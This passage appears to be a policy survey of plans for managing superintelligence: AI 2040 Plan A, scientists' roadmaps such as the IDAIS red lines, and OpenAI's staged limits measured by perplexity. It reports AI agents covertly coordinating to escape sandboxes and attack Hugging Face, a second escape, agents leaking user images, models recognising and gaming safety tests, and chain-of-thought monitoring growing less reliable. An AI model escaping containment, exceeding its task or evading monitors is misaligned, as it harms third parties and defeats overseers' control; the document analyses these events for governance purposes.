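Kokotajlo replies that the sacrifice should be large, or countries would threaten each other's data centres over ordinary trade disputes. He expects they would make it if a project were frightening enough. If they did not, they would presumably have judged the risk fairly low after years of open research, which he considers better than the present race. But his argument relies on governments judging the risk correctly, which is what he thinks they are most likely to get wrong.

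Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked whether it was real.

His main alternative is to stop building chips and data centres, and let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. If that deal broke down, countries would need years to build more compute. Larsen agrees that limits on compute would be easier to enforce, and Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version.

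They still have reasons to prefer more compute. A safe method might need ten times as much computation as a dangerous one, and people with plenty of chips could still use it. For example, they could keep models that reason in readable text instead of switching to more efficient ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. Davidson accepts that this is a big advantage and isn't sure which approach is safer, though he leans towards starting with algorithms.

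According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen says the authors' version makes sense only if fast growth in compute brings large benefits and both monitoring and the threat of destruction are reliable. Davidson has given good reasons to doubt that the threat is reliable.

### Can governments hold back algorithms?

Publishing research gives hidden projects ideas they can use. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that governments should instead punish researchers who spread advances in AI, because otherwise someone might publish a method so efficient that people could build superintelligence on modest hardware.

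The group replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, but that it was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret without the other finding out. Kokotajlo added that Chinese spies probably get American companies' algorithms already, so publication reveals less than it seems to.

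AI 2040 also predicts that publication would slow research, since a company would profit less from a discovery it had to share. This may be too optimistic, because companies and academics have voluntarily published many of the most important advances in AI, and the first company to use a new method can still gain customers before others copy it.

Another commenter imagined how regulation might work in practice. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its chatbot smoother to use and seem smarter, though standard tests don't show the improvement in intelligence. An American agency with 200 staff is busy with complaints about biased chatbots and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the technique. A month later, signs emerge that it makes models more deceptive, and the president has to persuade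 several world leaders to reverse its adoption. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half.

The story is persuasive because nobody in it needs to cheat. The commenter would rather dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be more threatening if everyone else had stopped.

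### Would the two governments agree?

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and believe that their position will improve with time. They might change their minds after more serious accidents, or if they realised that they wouldn't catch up with the United States before it had superintelligence. He tentatively thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. The authors also expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

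He argues that governments can change course quickly, noting that the Trump administration went from condemning AI regulation to ordering a halt to a Claude model's deployment. The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, most of which begin a few months before AI can automate AI research. Players fairly often agree to shut everything down, but usually only after an AI system has escaped, when it is too late.

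In about ten exercises, the players started with an informal agreement to attempt something like Plan A. These went much better on average, though roughly two failed in a similar way. In one of them, the countries cut compute sharply without making research transparent and learned little about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises are useful for finding weak points, but they provide little evidence about whether real governments would reach the agreement.

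The researcher Richard Ngo criticised the scenario for assuming that each country's AI policy would centre on its rival, and Kokotajlo now wishes it had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. He suggests requiring companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and training, which may now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. It would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones.

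Starting at home is also faster. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so a deal in 2029 might come after the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent.

### What if progress stalls?

AI might improve much more slowly than the authors expect. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* expresses regret that the scenario says little about this possibility. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". Governments would then have moved data centres abroad and made companies publish their secrets to prevent something that was still decades away. They could reduce the waste by starting with cheap measures, such as monitoring equipment in new data centres.

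Slow progress would also affect the choice between chips and algorithms. One commenter on Davidson's post doubts that current models are close to starting an intelligence explosion, but thinks their revenue pays for a huge stock of chips that would make any later breakthrough more dangerous. If that is right, a deal that let companies keep adding chips would make the problem worse.

Alignment research might stall instead. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the authors give too little thought to who would pay for it, and companies that have to publish their discoveries may not want to fund it. If researchers hadn't solved alignment by 2040, Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely. But the authors aim for about a decade because they expect treaties to decay, hidden projects to advance and dangerous AI to become cheaper to train. A thirty-year pause would have the same weaknesses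 they see in Plan S, and far more compute would be available if it failed.

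## Scientists' roadmaps for managing extreme AI risk

A small team wrote *AI 2040* and could settle its disputes by choosing one version of the story. Since 2023, much larger groups of scientists have tried to write programmes that people with very different views of AI can all support. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* include Dan Hendrycks, who expects states to deter each other by sabotage; Sophie Toura of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence; and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. All took part as individuals. Such a group was unlikely to agree on whether to build superintelligence, but it could agree on what researchers should do in the meantime, which is mostly what the scientists' roadmaps cover.

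### Rules that tighten as AI improves

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is the first full statement of a scientists' roadmap. In a few pages, it proposes a research agenda and a list of powers that governments should have. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and four scholars at Chinese universities.

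Some of the research they want needs breakthroughs, because nobody yet knows how to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, make them behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, or understand how they reach decisions. Other research would help governments manage the risk while those problems remain unsolved, for example by testing models for dangerous abilities. The scientists acknowledge that tests can find a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a slightly different setup might reveal it. Any rule that depends on tests therefore needs a large safety margin.

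"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asks major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. A company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research would have to spend at least $3 billion of it on this work. The target would be hard to audit, because work that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product, and a company could relabel a lot of ordinary development as safety.

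Their main governance idea is that strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress is slow. This lets people who disagree about timelines sign the same paper, because someone who doesn't expect AGI before 2060 gives up little by accepting rules that would not apply until then.

Suppose tests suggest that a developer's next model could copy itself to other servers and resist being shut down. Under their proposals:

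- The government would already know about the model, because developers would have to register frontier systems and give outside auditors deep access from the start of development.
- The developer would have to make a safety case. The government would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.
- If the case failed, the government could restrict the model's autonomy, demand security that would keep out state-backed hackers, or halt development until "adequate protections" were ready.
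- If the model later caused harm that the developer could have foreseen and prevented, the developer would be liable.

Until such laws exist, companies would publish "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

This goes well beyond a reporting law, because the official who reads an alarming report could order a halt. But the authors don't set the capability levels that would trigger each rule or explain how anyone would decide that protections were adequate. They also say little about a competitor abroad, except that national institutions should be able to help arrange international agreements. They admit that the research may not succeed in time, and that "extreme governance measures" would be needed if safety remains too difficult. They don't describe those measures, which could take the form of MIRI's treaty.

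### Red lines across the US–China divide

Several of the same scientists have tried to fill the international gap by meeting in person. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS) in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs. The participants are mostly Chinese and Western scientists, with some governance experts and a few company employees. They typically discuss technical and policy questions, write a joint statement and present it to policymakers.

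| Meeting | What the scientists agreed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Countries need to coordinate on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good", and states should prepare jointly for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine their developers' control, so red lines must be verifiable |

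The most specific of these is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting. Its signatories, who include the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, say that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
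- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The scientists also proposed an international audit of each country's AI rules. Countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued later in Venice, calls for an international body where national safety authorities would agree on model registration, tripwires and contingency plans. It also calls for global funds for verification research, so that states could eventually check each other's claims.

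The proposed enforcement is strong for a consensus document, but exclusion from markets only works if large economies are willing to use it against each other. Neither statement covers the possibility that the United States or China fails the audit. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit them to anything.

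The cyberattack line was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from a supposedly secure internal environment (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Agents like these could very likely also cause serious financial losses. OpenAI paused some of its training, but no agreement between governments required it to.

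The line on self-improvement has a different weakness, because a manager who authorizes a month of automated AI research has arguably given explicit human approval, even if nobody reads most of the results.

### Agreeing on research and evidence

The Singapore Consensus gets wider agreement by leaving policy out. The first edition, in 2025, reflected the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article from the Singaporean side. For the 2026 edition, the writers drew on existing research agendas and sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all conference participants. They revised it through several rounds of written and in-person comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part.

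They agreed on four areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient. Societal resilience became a separate area in 2026 because incidents had shown that prevention often fails.

For the transition to superintelligence, the most important priorities concern AI that helps to build and supervise other AI. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside their own companies, and people may struggle to check whether that oversight works. The contributors want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, measures of how much AI research is automated, and ways for authorities to learn about powerful systems that companies use only internally. They also want hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing secrets. MIRI's treaty and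 Plan A both need that technology, so this research would be useful to supporters of either.

The contributors explain that rivals can often share safety research without giving up much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. So by their own account, part of the problem falls under policy research, which they left out of scope.

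The International AI Safety Report is meant instead to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, published in February. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UK, nominated members of an advisory panel, but the United States is not on the published list. The panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The writers include Tom Davidson, who warns that Plan A's growing stock of compute could make a later intelligence explosion much faster, and Sayash Kapoor, who expects slow-moving institutions to limit the pace of change.

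The writers found that AI capabilities were improving quickly but unevenly, and that evidence for several risks was growing. They also found that safety testing had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They left out several subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Two shorter updates appeared between the editions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), published in November, covers technical safeguards and risk management.

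The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad the harm could be. The report leaves that judgment to governments and makes no policy recommendations.

### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* takes nearly the opposite approach. It asks for one drastic policy and includes almost no detail. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until two conditions are met:

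1. There is broad scientific consensus that "it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is strong public buy-in.

The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon were among the early signatories, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories, who then numbered just over 50,000, the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The statement has no time limit, unlike the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause.

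The first condition requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, so evidence that one careful laboratory could do it would not be enough if a careless competitor might get there first. But nobody has the job of deciding when a consensus exists, and a government that wanted to start building could pick sympathetic experts. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree to meet the second condition. The organisers' polling found 64% agreement with their position and 5% support for the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

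The statement also leaves open who would enforce the ban. Anthony Aguirre, who now runs the institute, was much more specific in September 2026. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asks every country to require licences, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. The original statement would probably have lost many of its signatories if it had included that list, since someone can oppose a rush to superintelligence without wanting executives to face criminal charges.

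### Why the roadmaps stop where they do

Fewer people will sign a document that commits them to more, so each of the roadmaps leaves something out.

| Document | Enforcement | Order of steps | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper | National licences, liability and halts | Rules tighten at capability levels still to be set | None, though halts last until protections are "adequate" |
| IDAIS statements | Market access depends on an audit | National authorities first, a global regime later | A regime that prevents catastrophically dangerous models |
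| Singapore Consensus | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| International AI Safety Report | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Statement on Superintelligence | None | Ban first | Ban can end once two conditions are met |

The Statement on Superintelligence is short because its organisers wanted to make it widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. The *Science* paper proposes measures meant to be politically feasible despite disagreement about timelines.

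Scientists also have no special authority over political choices. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that researchers from rival countries can work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing trade secrets. But she thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from the technology altogether.

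This division of labour is sensible as long as somebody does the other half. At a summit in India in February 2026, Bengio and the social scientist Alondra Nelson said that a layer was missing between scientific evidence and legislation, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. They suggested that scientists set out possible courses of action without dictating the choice. That would help, because governments can currently welcome a report on the evidence without having to consider how to respond.

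Scientists' proposals have become more specific since the escapes of 2026. In October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They want developers to keep advanced models off external networks at first, under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and he attributes the incidents mainly to bad engineering. That does not necessarily count against containment standards, which also address bad engineering.

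### What governments have adopted

Governments have gone furthest on testing. Several have set up AI safety institutes, as the scientists in Venice wanted, and the United States has sometimes acted when models showed worrying capabilities. It had Anthropic restrict access to two models because of their cyber abilities, and in the summer of 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

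These interventions resemble the halts that the *Science* paper proposed, but they lack the automatic trigger, and national security concerns seem to explain them better than the scientists' influence does. The White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities would lead officials to intervene again.

If-then commitments are common among companies. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. They found that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law, but that most risk management was still voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires some risk assessment, and the EU's technology chief told Reuters that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, but it has no formal enforcement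 mechanism. China's main AI conference released a governance plan with detailed safety proposals in July 2025, but AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

The more demanding recommendations have made little progress. Spending on capabilities still outpaces spending on safety, according to the Singapore Consensus, so the one-third target is far from being met. There are no binding international red lines. In one week of September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while 22 countries declared that it must stay under human control. That same week, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, a year after an earlier campaign had asked them to agree on red lines.

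Governments' priorities may be part of the explanation. Before a United Nations dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Only governments ranked first capacity-building, which broadly means helping countries develop and use AI themselves.

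## OpenAI's plan: iterative deployment, shared standards and limits on superintelligence

OpenAI is among the companies that those scientists want governments to regulate, and it now asks for some of the same rules. It has never put its plan for superintelligence in a single document, and the pieces are spread across essays, policies and announcements. Roughly, OpenAI wants to release stronger systems step by step, learn from each one, hold back the most dangerous ones until safeguards are ready, and persuade its rivals to accept the same limits.

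### How the plan developed

Two documents from 2023 contain most of the basic ideas. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, chief executive Sam Altman argued for releasing weaker systems first, so that the world would have more than one chance to get AGI right. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, president Greg Brockman and then-chief scientist Ilya Sutskever suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI improves each year, and that a body like the IAEA could inspect the most powerful projects. They didn't want such rules to cover ordinary AI because they thought this would "water down the focus" on superintelligence, The Decoder reported.

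The most concrete part of the plan is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023. It relies on capability thresholds, measured levels of ability beyond which a developer must show specified safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the highest level, Critical, for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

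OpenAI's policy papers of 2025 and 2026 add more aims than steps. In November 2025, OpenAI recommended that frontier developers agree on shared safety principles, and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, deals mostly with the economy and society but also calls for monitoring the risk that people lose control of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pushes “people-first” AI policy as scrutiny of leadership grows* (2026). In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", but it doesn't say what would start or end such a period.

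OpenAI also wants power to be widely spread, and argued in June 2026 that this would be safer than leaving it with a few companies, governments or individuals. That view gives it reason to be wary of putting superintelligence in one supervised laboratory, such as ControlAI's GUARD, so it needs rules that many competing developers can follow at once.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expresses much more alarm than the company does in its policy papers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety rules exist. Yet he also wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher. He thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier, and he notes that alignment progress has usually come from the same research that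 made models more capable.

Pachocki thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence, since people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems against other AI. This need is real, but the argument applies however capable models become, because each stronger attacker justifies a stronger defender and the same methods can produce both. Pachocki sensibly warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, but he doesn't explain how a company would know when it had started to do so.

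### Why release AI in steps?

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each. Suppose a company releases an assistant that can send emails, and it sometimes forwards private messages to the wrong person. The harm is limited, and before anyone lets the assistant manage a bank account, the company fixes the fault and customers learn to check what it does. If the company had waited to release anything until it had a far more capable system, the same fault might have first appeared when the system was managing a hospital's records.

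OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the scientific version of this case, arguing that developers have to test systems in the real world because nobody can predict every alignment problem from theory. This seems right, though incomplete. Pachocki admits that researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise from their training to new situations, and without one they have little choice but to experiment.

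The approach only works under certain conditions:

- Each model is similar enough to the last that old failures are a guide to new ones.
- Developers notice the failures.
- People can recover from them.
- Developers fix the underlying cause before they build something much stronger.
- Competition leaves them enough time to do so.

Recursive self-improvement would make nearly all of these assumptions less likely to hold. If AI systems design their own successors, one model may differ greatly from the next, and the time between them may shrink to weeks. A deceptive model that behaves well only when it detects that people are watching could also pass every early test and mislead its developers about its safety.

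Other problems produce no failure to learn from. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that competition would push people to hand over more and more authority to AI even if developers had solved alignment. A firm that removes a slow human reviewer may become more profitable. To the firm, that looks like a successful deployment, and so does handing over more authority next time.

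### The Hugging Face attack

This approach faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's duties to its nonprofit mission, says the attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions over one weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, and METR, which evaluates frontier models, later investigated it.

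OpenAI seems to have had a warning. Not For Private Gain's account implies that staff had discovered models coordinating to escape, fixed part of the problem and restarted work on the same models. The agents then found another way to reach the internet.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains some of what went wrong. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training and testing run in which models used tools. It also found shared services in its research systems that might be vulnerable. Fixing these problems took expensive engineering but no scientific breakthrough, so OpenAI could have done much of it before the attack.

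Pachocki notes that the agents didn't try to trick people into helping them during the attack, which suggests that this part of their alignment training had worked. But they did other things that were outside their task and contrary to the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. They had apparently learned one boundary but not the more general principle behind it.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned run. Automated monitors now check the internal activity of the models they cover and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the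 activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

That is far better than letting an attack run for a weekend. But 17,000 actions in 48 hours is about 350 an hour, so agents working at the same pace could still do a lot before anyone stopped them, and faster or more careful agents could do more.

The Preparedness Framework had some effect too. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The rule was more than public relations, because it delayed OpenAI's most valuable product by several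 weeks, although OpenAI both set the rule and judged when it had complied.

### The September pause

On 20 September, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI had to pause work again. It halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after another model escaped a sandbox and reached the internet, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that agents had leaked users' images.

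Both escapes did limited damage and OpenAI stopped work each time, which a supporter of iterative deployment could fairly cite in its defense. But OpenAI was learning too slowly to stay ahead of its models. It spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes after the July escape, and a similar escape still happened in September.

The escapes also show a gap in the original idea. Altman argued in 2023 for releasing products gradually, but *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the model behind the August slowdown was unreleased. Careful release cannot protect Hugging Face from an attack by a model that no customer has used, so the gradual steps have to begin during training.

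OpenAI has accepted this. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI training can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The rule is good, but it came late, after OpenAI had already trained and released its first model with a Critical rating.

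The slowdown also did not stop research. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, while some training was on hold. Other developers did not have to follow, and Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI concludes that a company shouldn't have to slow down alone.

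### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers adopt shared limits, starting from two principles. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

OpenAI worries that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People could hardly supervise a system whose plans none of them could follow, even if it were perfectly aligned. Aguirre also thinks that solving alignment would not be enough, but he would ban superintelligence for now, while OpenAI would let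 it advance in stages.

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI justifies both building AI and limiting it on the grounds that AI should empower people and leave them in control. But these two aims can conflict. If AI tools make people more capable, that would justify raising the limits. People would then need more AI to understand the stronger AI that the higher limits allowed, and someone would have to decide whether they were still in control or only had AI's help.

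OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Its main monitoring method so far is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing the contents of this text during training, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to hide bad intentions there.

Pachocki reports that this method is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at reasoning about their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra performs better than its predecessors but is harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that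 examine a model's internal activity.

This makes monitorability a good choice for the first test. It matters for almost every other safeguard, and a strict version might soon stop developers. But the prospect of being stopped will also tempt developers to agree on a lenient version.

### Measuring progress with perplexity

Developers need some way to tell when they have reached a threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

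perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*]

Suppose a model reads three tokens and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of their negative logarithms is about 1.39, and exp(1.39) is about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this score, which would be about 1.39 here and 0 for a perfect predictor.

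Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a collection of its internal code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them alongside the abilities Pachocki associates with each level. The third column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chains of thought |
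| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki can't predict |

The next step he describes is therefore about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. When OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself as early as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a named milestone in monitoring, and then move to the next limit.

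Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity would still work if developers learned to train equally good models with less compute. But inspectors would need access to a model to measure its perplexity, whereas they can count chips without that access.

Pachocki acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. Abilities have tended to appear as it falls, but it doesn't show what a model can do. Each company also uses its own data. Even on the same text, results depend on how a model divides the text into tokens. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* tries to correct for this. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. That difference is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs.

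The lowest possible score is also unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the reducible error if the minimum were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have let OpenAI develop GPT-5.2. He still thinks the measure is useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR does too, and calls it a natural one to build limits around.

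Another problem is technical. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, finds that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model answers ten questions correctly, each with 60% confidence. Its perplexity is 1.67. Another answers nine correctly with 99% confidence but gets the tenth wrong, giving the right answer a probability of only 40%. Its perplexity is 1.11, a much better score even though it is less accurate.

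Anthropic's chief scientific officer, Jared Kaplan, adds that companies could game the measure, and that limiting it might push them to improve models after the initial training instead, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). Anthropic would rather use several measures, which is compatible with Pachocki's proposal because he also wants other measurements. Companies would at least need a common test text that none of them had trained on, which an independent body would probably have to keep secret.

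### A limit with no number

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the November proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The blogger Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of setting no limits at all.

Suppose three companies agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until they could monitor their models reliably. One reaches 0.70, runs its own tests, declares its monitoring reliable and continues past that level. The other two think the tests were too easy. Under the proposal as written, they could complain or continue too, and they would have a strong commercial reason to continue.

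OpenAI answers that a company that holds back alone loses ground to competitors, so the most cautious developers could end up with the least influence. The September pause offers some support for this, since Altman and Brockman say it came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki similarly warns about control of the technology passing to whoever refuses to slow down. Shared standards would let a company stop without giving its rivals an advantage.

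This is a strong argument for shared rules, but it makes enforcement more important. If slowing down alone is too risky for a company, so is keeping an agreement that its rivals are secretly breaking.

Elsewhere OpenAI has been somewhat more specific. Pachocki suggested in September that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce mandatory safety standards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports, and for the United States to take the lead. Neither document proposes a law that a government could pass, whereas Anthropic has proposed one. Altman presents perplexity as a way to build on the White House accord, but that has no enforcer either.

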